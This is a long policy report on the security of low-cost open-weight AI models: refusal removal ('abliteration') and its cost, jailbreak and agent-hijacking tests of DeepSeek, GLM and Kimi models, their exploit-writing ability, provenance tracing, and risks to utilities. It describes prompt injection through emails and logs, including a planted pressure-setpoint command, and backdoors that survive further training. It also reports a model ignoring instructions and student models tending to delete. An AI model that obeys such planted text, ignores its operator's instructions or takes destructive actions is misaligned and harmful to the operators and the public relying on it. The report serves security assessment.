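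The Irish Times report gives no success rate and doesn't say whether the answers were accurate. But Google didn't dispute the basic finding. It called abliteration a known technical challenge for all open models and said it evaluates its own models before release. Meta declined to comment.

Losing refusals is more serious in a more capable model. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examines an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build working cyberattacks on its own. Stokel-Walker reports that once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Removal may have made less difference than this suggests, because simple techniques had already got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of Anthropic's simulated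 attacks.

Some altered models refuse more often. Another version of GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5 per cent of harmful requests, its maker claims.

### What removal costs

Removing a model's refusals has been inexpensive for years. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, using technology available in 2024. The Financial Times removed refusals from Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. The chief executive of Alice told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough, though presumably only for small models. When Google released Gemma 4, the developer of the removal tool had an altered version within 90 minutes.

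Larger models cost more to alter, but the cost is not prohibitive. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's analysis, puts the cost of altering GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. Researchers have also demonstrated targeted removal of refusals on Moonshot's Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters.

Running such a model costs far more than altering it, because the model needs hardware that few individuals own. A hosting company could run it for customers, but this was still rare in October 2025. Only one of the 529 models then available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, was uncensored.

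Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. According to Tech Against Terrorism, altered models can perform measurably worse, and the procedure is uncertain and often damaging at the scale of frontier models. In July 2026 Aleksander Fafuła reported side effects on decision-making in altered models from several families. Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured losses in reasoning models.

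*Uncensored AI in the Wild* argues instead that altered models perform about as well as the originals on ordinary tasks, but its own test only weakly supports this. About 3 per cent of the altered models' replies were errors or nonsense, compared with none from the unaltered models, which suggests that the alterations rarely wreck a model. But the test used only unsafe prompts rather than ordinary tasks, and a fluent answer can still be wrong. The loss of ability probably varies a good deal with the model and the skill of the person altering it.

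An attacker can also work around a modest loss of capability. The same study cites a team that used an uncensored model to write basic malware, then had a more capable model improve it, even though the second model still had its safety restrictions.

### American models and Chinese models

None of this depends on distillation or on where a model was made. Meta's Llama is the most frequently altered family, with 4,386 of the 8,608 repositories in the 2025 study, about half. Chinese models are catching up as they become more popular. Qwen's share of the altered models rose from 16.6 per cent before March 2025 to 32.1 per cent afterwards. The share of Google's Gemma also rose, from 4.2 to 11.9 per cent. American models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-2, also lost most of their refusals by accident when they were compressed.

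The people who remove a model's refusals may also be from a different country than its developer. At the end of August 2026, an American start-up called Abliteration released a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without its refusals, for offensive cyber work and security testing. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, reports the company's claim that the model keeps the original's reasoning and programming skills. The model still won't write about self-harm or the sexual abuse of children. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objected that an American company was selling dangerous capabilities without any regulation. GLM-5.3's safeguards may already have been weak when Z.ai released it, but Abliteration deliberately weakened them further.

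## Safety and security tests of low-cost released models

A low-cost model can have weak safeguards at release, before anyone else alters it. In 2025, testers used common jailbreaks to bypass the refusals of DeepSeek's models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, resisted public jailbreaks much better, but it was also far more capable and still helped testers build cyberattacks.

### DeepSeek's models in 2025

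Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania tested R1 in January 2025, days after its release. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used a program that searched automatically for jailbreaks. R1 fulfilled all 50 requests. The same method worked on 96 per cent of requests to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86 per cent of those to OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26 per cent of those to OpenAI's o1-preview.

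Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including distillation, might have compromised R1's safety. This is hard to infer from the test, because Llama, which Meta trained from scratch at great expense, refused only two more requests than R1 did.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a broader evaluation that September. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST (2025) reported that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, the May 2025 version of R1, responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

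Those requests were wrapped in a jailbreak, so R1 may still have declined most plain ones.

Filters on the providers' servers may also explain part of the gap between 94 and 8 per cent. TechRepublic says that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the vendors' services, but it can't have done this for GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are secret. Their results may therefore include the effect of filters that R1 didn't have. gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so it could be run without those filters. If TechRepublic's range of 5 to 12 per cent for the American models includes gpt-oss, filters can't explain the whole gap.

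CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on the American models.

This ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. If attackers hijacked 1 per cent of the American agents, the DeepSeek rate would be 12 per cent; at 5 per cent, it would be 60 per cent. A water company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know the actual rate.

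Axios also reports that CAISI found GPT-5 mini cost 35 per cent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

### Political words and insecure code

A model can also harm an honest user by writing insecure code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 did this more often when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike's researchers combined 50 programming tasks with about 120 trigger phrases and tested every combination five times. They ran R1's weights themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's service couldn't affect the results.

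R1 wrote code with vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt contained no trigger phrase, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike described this rise of 8 percentage points as an increase of almost 50 per cent. It amounts to about one more flawed program in every 12.

The 27 per cent rate for Tibet could be off by about five percentage points either way by chance, because the test gives 250 replies per phrase (50 tasks, each run five times). The most striking result among some 120 phrases will also tend to overstate the typical effect. The pattern across sensitive phrases is therefore better evidence than the result for any single phrase.

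As controls, CrowdStrike gave R1 the same tasks without a trigger phrase and gave Western models the same prompts. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases, whereas the Western models nearly always wrote it. In another comparison, R1 left serious security flaws in a website for a Uyghur community centre but only milder ones in a similar site for a football fan club.

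CrowdStrike thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to sabotage code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had taught it negative associations with certain words, which affected the code it wrote. If so, the insecure code is a side effect of a restriction DeepSeek added, rather than a result of losing a safeguard.

CrowdStrike sells protection against insecure software, so it benefits from attention to the problem. Booz Allen reported in June 2026 on more than 2,800 coding trials with four Chinese models. It has a different interest, because it earns nearly all its revenue from the US government.

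### GLM-5.2

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release in November 2025. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI's July evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), has the most detailed results on refusals. Testers gave the model 30 requests on subjects such as sabotage, writing attack code and evading security software. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because honest security staff ask many of the same technical questions. The testers also tried 30 public jailbreaks and kept the most effective one for each model.

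GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests, with or without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks often made its replies less detailed, so an attacker who used one might get a less useful answer. GLM-5.2 did worse on sensitive biology questions, answering more of them than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models tested.

GLM-5.2 also resisted agent hijacking well. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in the emails, calendars and documents that an agent handled in a simulated office, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When a program kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones. The 2025 result for DeepSeek is therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

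However, GLM-5.2 never refused in any of the ten tasks where CAISI asked it to build an exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to crash software or take control of it. For each task, CAISI gave the model a vulnerable version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model had up to 300 turns per task.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* similarly reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. This is consistent with CAISI's results. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious requests, but these were single questions with an explicit bad purpose, which an attacker can easily leave out. CAISI found no refusals in its exploit tasks, where the model worked step by step and was given no such purpose.

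Complying with an exploit task isn't necessarily a fault, since companies pay security researchers to do the same work. But a model on a private machine has no information about who is asking except the text of the request.

CAISI's comparison with American models has the same weakness as in 2025. In the refusal tests, CAISI left the American providers' filters on and ran the Chinese models without filters. The results fairly represent what an attacker can get from each model, since CAISI used the publicly available versions and ran GLM-5.2 as someone hosting it privately would. But they don't show which company trained its model more firmly to refuse.

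CAISI also tested a version of GLM-5.2 with weights stored at 8 bits, apparently the one that Z.ai offers its customers. It checked the effects of the compression by repeating a science test and a mathematics test, which wouldn't necessarily reveal a loss of refusals. Kadadekar's results suggest that 8-bit compression rarely causes much loss, but they come from much smaller models.

### How capable GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are

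The table gives two of CAISI's hacking scores. ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8 and measures how far a model gets towards full control. CTF-Archive is a set of difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI turned off the American providers' filters for these evaluations to test what the models could do.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
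| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI compares models across several tests by estimating one ability score for each model and one difficulty score for each task. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so the stronger model's odds are 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance.

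By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. A trends report by the UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best closed models at four to seven months. A single score can hide uneven skills, however. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed the early stages of an attack but failed to carry it through, and that it finished none of the company's long attack scenarios.

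Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better a month later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports ExploitBench scores of 32 per cent for K3 and 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets attackers run any program they like on the target. The most capable models achieved it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

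The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, starting from a foothold inside it. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

The model's safeguards did not stop the exploit tasks or the network attack. The institutes first reported their results before Moonshot had published the weights, so they presumably used a hosted version. If so, any filters on that service also failed to stop the attempts.

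The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. It represented a corporate network, not the equipment that runs a power station or a waterworks. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems once someone has given it initial access. That finding is still relevant to small utilities, whose office networks may be poorly defended.

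### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote a commentator who believed no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay.

Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all the gains come from later training. Z.ai writes that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that it more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation tests. Z.ai has a commercial reason to publish high scores, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*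 (2026).

CAISI's own assessment, published on 17 September, concluded that GLM-5.3 is the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted by Fasano and colleagues. In October, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. This behaviour could affect an operator who uses the model as an agent, even without an attacker.

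The safeguards that Z.ai added are harder to assess. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai said it would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users through a "trusted access" programme. An identity check can protect a hosted service but not a downloaded copy of the model.

Fasano and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but didn't work against Claude with its safeguards on. Claude's safeguards include protections on Anthropic's servers, so the result compares the two products as an attacker would find them and doesn't show how much of the difference comes from refusal training.

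*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's restrictions gave defenders two weeks at most.

### Ability and refusals together

An attacker's chance of success on a given request is roughly the chance that the model complies multiplied by the chance that it then completes the task.

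An attacker might prefer a less capable model if it lacks safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a closed model could complete 60 per cent of attacks, but its safeguards block 95 per cent of attempts, so an attacker succeeds 3 per cent of the time. A weaker open-weight model that completes only 20 per cent of attacks but never refuses gives the attacker a 20 per cent chance of success.

Irregular's tests show how quickly a model's ability to carry out attacks can change. GLM-5.2 complied with exploit tasks but completed none of the company's long attack scenarios. About two months later, GLM-5.3 could complete some of them. This made GLM-5.3's weak refusals more useful to an attacker, even if they were no weaker than GLM-5.2's.

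An attacker with a private copy can also try again as often as the hardware allows, because no provider can close the account. If Kimi K3's one success in ten reflects its true success rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Alarms on a real network would reduce that chance, since each failed attempt could alert the defenders.

The same abilities help people who find and fix flaws. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A small utility without such access could use GLM-5.3 to check its own systems, provided it has someone who can repair the flaws the model finds. But attackers may be able to exploit a flaw before utilities can fix it.

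### Testing the claim of stripped safeguards

The weak refusals in these tests don't show that anyone removed safeguards, even if the models were distilled from American ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot distilled American models, and the security company Graphistry has suggested that GLM-5.2 was one of the products, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

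GLM-5.2 doesn't fit that explanation well. A company trying to strip a model's refusals would be unlikely to release one that still declines most openly malicious requests and resists public jailbreaks. Z.ai more likely trained the model to refuse requests with a stated criminal purpose and didn't train it to refuse exploit work, either by choice or because those refusals would annoy programmers and security staff.

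R1 fits the explanation slightly better, but it could equally have failed under jailbreaks because brief or poor training never taught it to refuse reliably. Llama did almost as badly in Cisco's test.

Distillation might also have limited what the models can do, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that it could explain Kimi K3's weaker exploit scores. This is plausible if the American models' safeguards kept exploit code out of the answers that Moonshot collected. Those safeguards would then have reduced Kimi K3's abilities without teaching it to refuse. However, neither institute tested this, and Kimi K3 may just have had less training on exploit tasks.

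All these tests compare different companies' finished models, which differ in their starting weights, training data and server filters. A direct test of distillation's effect would start with a student model that had not yet seen any answers from American models. Researchers would train one copy on Claude's answers and another on the same number of answers from an unrelated source. They would then give the same harmful requests to both copies, the original student model and Claude, with Claude's server filters off.

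If both copies refused less often than the original, the likely cause would be further training of any kind. If only the copy trained on Claude's answers refused less often, the cause would be something in those answers. If both copies refused as often as the original but less often than Claude, Claude's refusals would have failed to transfer. None of these results would show that anyone deliberately removed the refusals, because that requires evidence of intent.

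Government testers could already do part of this. CAISI had versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview without server filters for its capability tests, but it didn't use them in its refusal tests. Testing those versions with the same 30 malicious requests would show how much of the American advantage comes from the models themselves.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 can also be compared because they share a base model. Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards far more easily than CAISI got past those of GLM-5.2. The training that improved the model's hacking may also have weakened its refusals, but the testers used different requests and techniques, so the newer model's safeguards may not be weaker. Running the same test on both models would show whether they are. To find out whether training on answers from American models caused any decline, researchers would also need the versions that Z.ai saved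 during training and the data it used between them.

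## How repackaged models enter products and infrastructure

Open-weight models often reach the public inside another company's product, under that company's name. Two House committees spent seven months of 2026 examining how this happens at three American companies: the rental site Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the results on 20 November, describes an inquiry into the models' origins and training, including possible unauthorised distillation, and into how companies acquire them. None of the three runs critical infrastructure, but a utility's suppliers could easily choose models in the same way.

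### Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly that the company relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee cited this remark in a letter asking Airbnb which Chinese models it used, and whether it ran them itself or reached them through a remote API. They also asked whether anyone had audited the weights for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) or "deliberately degraded safety guardrails".

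Airbnb told the investigators that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb said it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them.

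This answer weakened one of the original accusations. When the inquiry opened, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned that Chinese AI companies could give their government "data they collect from Airbnb and Anysphere". Alibaba has no obvious way to collect data from a copy of Qwen running on another company's American servers. By November the committees accepted that hosting on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China.

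The letter's safety argument also had a gap, since it relied on tests of a different company's model. The chairmen cited tests in which DeepSeek's R1 gave way to jailbreaks and wrote less secure code when prompts contained politically sensitive words. They argued that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" because the same Chinese content rules apply to Alibaba. Those rules could explain similar censorship, but they don't determine how well a company trains its model to resist jailbreaks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, resisted public jailbreaks far better than R1 did. Airbnb had also customised its models, so only a test of its own versions would show what they refuse. IANS reports the company's answers about hosting and volume, but no such test.

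Anysphere's Composer 2 is the clearest example of a model with a hidden origin. The company sold it as Cursor's own flagship model, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified the base, according to the committees' findings in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Until then, a software firm working for a utility could have written code with Composer 2 without knowing that a Chinese company had supplied the base model. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot and other companies of distilling American models, so Composer 2 may also have learned indirectly from Claude or GPT.

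The committees cited a post on X by DoorDash's founder, Andy Fang, in their letter to the company, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). DoorDash replied that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way. It defined "non-trivial" as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs each, so all 25 together could represent as little as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

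No disclosure rule seems to have brought any of these cases to light. Airbnb's chief executive talked about its models, DoorDash's founder posted online, and an outsider exposed Anysphere's. A similar case would be much harder to find at a company that says nothing about its models and sells no AI product for outsiders to probe, which probably describes most utilities.

The chairmen softened their tone during the inquiry. In April they had accused Airbnb of "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". By July they recognised that companies choose these models for practical reasons, including lower costs and less reliance on a few closed suppliers (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026). Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking in the part of the final report it reviewed. Chinese experts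 quoted by Global Times called the request to DoorDash politically motivated and warned that it would raise costs for American businesses.

The refusal rates that Bot Mutiny quotes from the report are for a different model, Z.ai's newest. According to an assessment cited by the committees, someone could reduce that model's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for an estimated $4,400. That is more than Vonk's figure of $1,200 for altering GLM-5.3, but still cheap for an organised criminal group. The assessment concerns the deliberate removal of refusals after release, so it doesn't show that the models at Airbnb, Anysphere or DoorDash had lost any.

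### How many derivatives there are

Companies that download a model for free leave no purchase records, so estimates of how far Chinese models have spread depend on public counts. The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. *The ATOM Report* (2026) gives Qwen alone 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, compared with 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. Qwen's share of those downloads is 68 per cent, far above the committees' figure for all Chinese models, presumably because the comparison covers only nine large developers.

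Use would be a better measure than downloads. In April the House Select Committee on China repeated an estimate that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads had risen from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent by the end of 2025. The committee qualified the estimate with "reportedly", and it doesn't measure American use separately.

Derivatives are easier to count. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that Hugging Face had over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. According to *The ATOM Report*, Qwen was already the most common base for new derivatives by June 2024. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10 per cent of new derivatives, despite few recent releases.

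The 100,000 figure shows how popular Qwen is as a base for other models, but not how many products contain it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts every altered copy of another model's weights as a derivative, but not a model that only borrows the design. Under such a definition, a student's weekend experiment, a compressed copy of an official model, and a model serving millions of customers each count once. A proprietary product like Composer 2 may not be counted, because its maker doesn't need to publish the weights.

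Few of these derivatives are advertised as lacking refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) traces 38 per cent of the uncensored models it identified to Chinese base models and 57 per cent to Western ones. Qwen accounts for 80 per cent of the Chinese group. If those shares hold across the 12,360 repositories in the study, about 3,800 contain uncensored versions of Qwen, or less than 4 per cent of Qwen's derivatives. Some of the rest may have lost refusals by accident.

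### Tracing a model's origin

A model published by an American company may have originated elsewhere. The American chipmaker NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on Qwen's weights, some on Llama's and some on its own, according to its documentation. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), from Cisco and the testing company VAIL, studied whether that ancestry was still detectable after NVIDIA's further training.

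The study compared models in two ways, by their weights and by their responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, it found the most similar models in a large catalogue and calculated what share of them were Qwen models.

| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of similar models, by weights | Qwen share of similar models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
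| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods ranked the three groups in the order that their documented ancestry would predict. NVIDIA's own models, in the middle row, resemble Qwen somewhat in behaviour, but their weights are no more similar than chance would suggest. One possible reason is that NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could pass on behaviour without passing on weights. Chang and colleagues warn that shared designs or other common data could have the same effect. The group also contains only about ten models.

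These averages can't prove the ancestry of a single model. Direct comparisons of two models work better. According to Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*, Cisco's own tool missed only four of 111 pairs in a test, in cases of extreme distillation or major changes to a model's structure. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, also report telling related models from unrelated ones using only the weights, across more than 110 pairs.

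But a utility that buys finished software usually can't access the weights. Even the behavioural method in the NVIDIA study needs the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, which many products don't reveal. The customer must then rely on the supplier, who may not know the model's origins either. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) describes dependencies hidden behind intermediate data sets, filters and teacher models. Some of the original developers learned of a dependency only when the researchers contacted them.

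Distillation from text makes this even harder. Chang and colleagues' definition of provenance includes fine-tuned models and formal distillation, but not a model that only learned from synthetic data. A record that followed this definition would link Composer 2 to Moonshot's base model, but might omit any training on answers collected from Claude, the link that most concerns US officials.

### What is known about infrastructure

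The House investigation provides little direct evidence that repackaged Chinese models are used in power, water, health care, transport or banking. In the foreword to their joint report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee cite a pharmacy's text about a prescription and a bank's text about an unusual purchase as examples of everyday AI, but they do not identify a pharmacy or bank that uses a Chinese model. By contrast, they describe operators of power grids, water systems and energy pipelines using DJI drones.

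In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects "companies and utilities" to put lower costs ahead of security. His prediction is plausible, but it isn't evidence about any particular utility.

The lack of named cases is weak evidence that there are none, because an operator might not know what is inside its suppliers' products, and the committees' first finding is that much of the use is hard to track. A repackaged model could reach a water company through a customer-service chatbot that works much like Airbnb's assistant, or through the firm that maintains its billing software, if that firm uses Cursor.

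### What an operator is exposed to

The danger from such a model depends mostly on what the operator lets it read and do. The table lists four common roles, ordered from least to most access to physical equipment.

| Role | Access | Main exposure | When refusals matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Reads email and documents, drafts text | Errors in letters; leaked documents after a hijacking | When the public can use it |
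| Code writer | Writes or changes software | Security flaws in working systems | When an intruder or dishonest employee uses it |
| Monitoring agent | Reads alarms, logs and sensor data, advises staff | Missed faults, false alarms, planted text in logs | Hardly ever |
| Agent able to change settings | Sends commands to equipment | A mistaken or planted command with physical effects | Occasionally, as an unreliable last check |

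Refusals make little difference when the person asking is trustworthy. An engineer who asks a model to summarise a pump's service history gets the same answer whether or not the model would explain how to make a bomb. Strong refusals can even hinder security staff who need help testing their own network, because the model may refuse requests that resemble an attacker's.

Safety controls matter more when the public can use the model, as with Airbnb's assistant. A customer might get a utility's chatbot to produce dangerous instructions, which would embarrass the company. But anyone who can get a repackaged Qwen model to do this could usually download an uncensored version instead, so the chatbot gives attackers little extra help. The company should worry more about what the chatbot can reveal about other customers.

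A model that writes code can do harm even when the request is ordinary. If a programmer asks for a login page, the model may write one with a security flaw that nobody notices before the page goes live. In CrowdStrike's tests, R1 often wrote insecure code even when the prompt contained nothing political, though CrowdStrike tested neither Qwen nor Composer 2. The danger to an operator also depends on where the code is used. A flaw in a billing page could expose customers' data, while one in a remote-access tool could help an attacker reach the equipment.

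Hijacking is the greater concern for agents. If an office agent at a water company receives 24 emails a year with hidden instructions, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21 per cent. For a model 12 times as easy to hijack, which was the average ratio CAISI found in 2025 for agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model, the chance is about 95 per cent.

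The choice of model matters in this example, but even the better model has a one in five chance of failing within a year. In practice, an attacker who finds wording that works will send it again, so the attempts wouldn't be independent. The operator can limit the damage more reliably by restricting the agent's access. A hijacked agent that can read email but not send it could still corrupt a summary, but it couldn't email the company's network plans to a stranger.

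A monitoring agent can cause harm even if it only gives advice. Some of the logs it reads contain text that outsiders choose, such as the user name entered at a login page, and an attacker could use that text to tell the agent to ignore an intrusion. Even without an attacker, an agent that checks 10,000 readings a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand produces ten false alarms daily, and staff may start to ignore its alerts.

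When an agent can change settings, its mistakes can have physical effects. Good refusal behaviour might stop it from obeying an openly destructive command, but a planted instruction can look like routine work, such as "raise the pressure setpoint to 7 bar for the scheduled test". The model can't recognise that as an attack without information showing that no test was scheduled. Testing refusals also wouldn't have revealed the tendency to delete that Dang and colleagues found in their student models.

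Those student models obeyed an explicit ban on destruction at least 97 per cent of the time in nearly every setting. That rate is good for a language model but poor for a control system, because an agent that faced 200 such decisions a month could break the rule up to six times. A pressure limit in the pump's own controller works regardless of which model gives the command or where that model came from.

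All of these problems are harder to fix when a model's origin is unknown. If researchers discover a backdoor in a base model, every company that uses a derivative needs to know, as Cisco's researchers point out in SecurityWeek's *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* (2026). After an incident, staff who don't know a model's ancestry can't tell whether the fault came from the original model or from later fine-tuning, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

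Chang and colleagues cite experiments in which deliberately planted backdoors survived later training, and others in which specially constructed backdoors passed from a teacher model to its student. A model that has been renamed and trained further may therefore still contain a backdoor. These experiments aren't evidence that Qwen or Kimi contains one, and American models can have hidden faults too.

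### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. DJI's drones spread in a similar way before the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

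The comparison works well for the economics. According to Bot Mutiny, the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. A small utility with a tight budget has much the same reasons for choosing a cheap Chinese model that a rural carrier had for choosing a cheap Chinese radio.

The comparison with Huawei works less well for control. A manufacturer that supplies updates or remote maintenance for equipment can stay connected to it for years. Model weights running on a company's own servers don't send data back to the publisher by themselves. Chang and colleagues note that a company can run a foreign open-weight model without its publisher having any continuing access or control. Data could still leave through the software around the model, for instance if a hijacked agent can send email. A remote API is much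 closer to the Huawei case, because the developer or host receives every prompt and can change the model at any time.

The committees also cite a Chinese military tender in July that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet, IANS reports. They point out that major American companies use some of the same model families. But using the same model doesn't connect its users to each other, and the isolated network shows how little users depend on an open-weight model's developer once they have downloaded it.

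A Chinese developer could still gain influence over users who depend on its models. The chairmen say that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage and spreads security weaknesses "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Widespread adoption of any model would spread its weaknesses, wherever it was developed. Downloadable models give the Party less leverage than a hosted service would, because a company can keep using the version it has already downloaded, though it may fall behind competitors with newer ones.

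Replacing a model should usually be cheaper too, because it requires no work on towers. DoorDash could switch models almost at once for most of its uses. A utility might need much longer, particularly if it has to retest software that affects its equipment. DoorDash estimated that replacing its most embedded model would take six months, compared with the years it took to replace Huawei's radios.

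But DoorDash knew which models it was using. A rural carrier could at least find its radios by visiting its masts, but a water company may have to ask each software supplier what its product contains. The supplier may then have to ask someone else. Before that developer identified Composer 2's base model, a customer would have depended entirely on Anysphere for the answer.

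## Reported attacks on critical infrastructure using low-cost models

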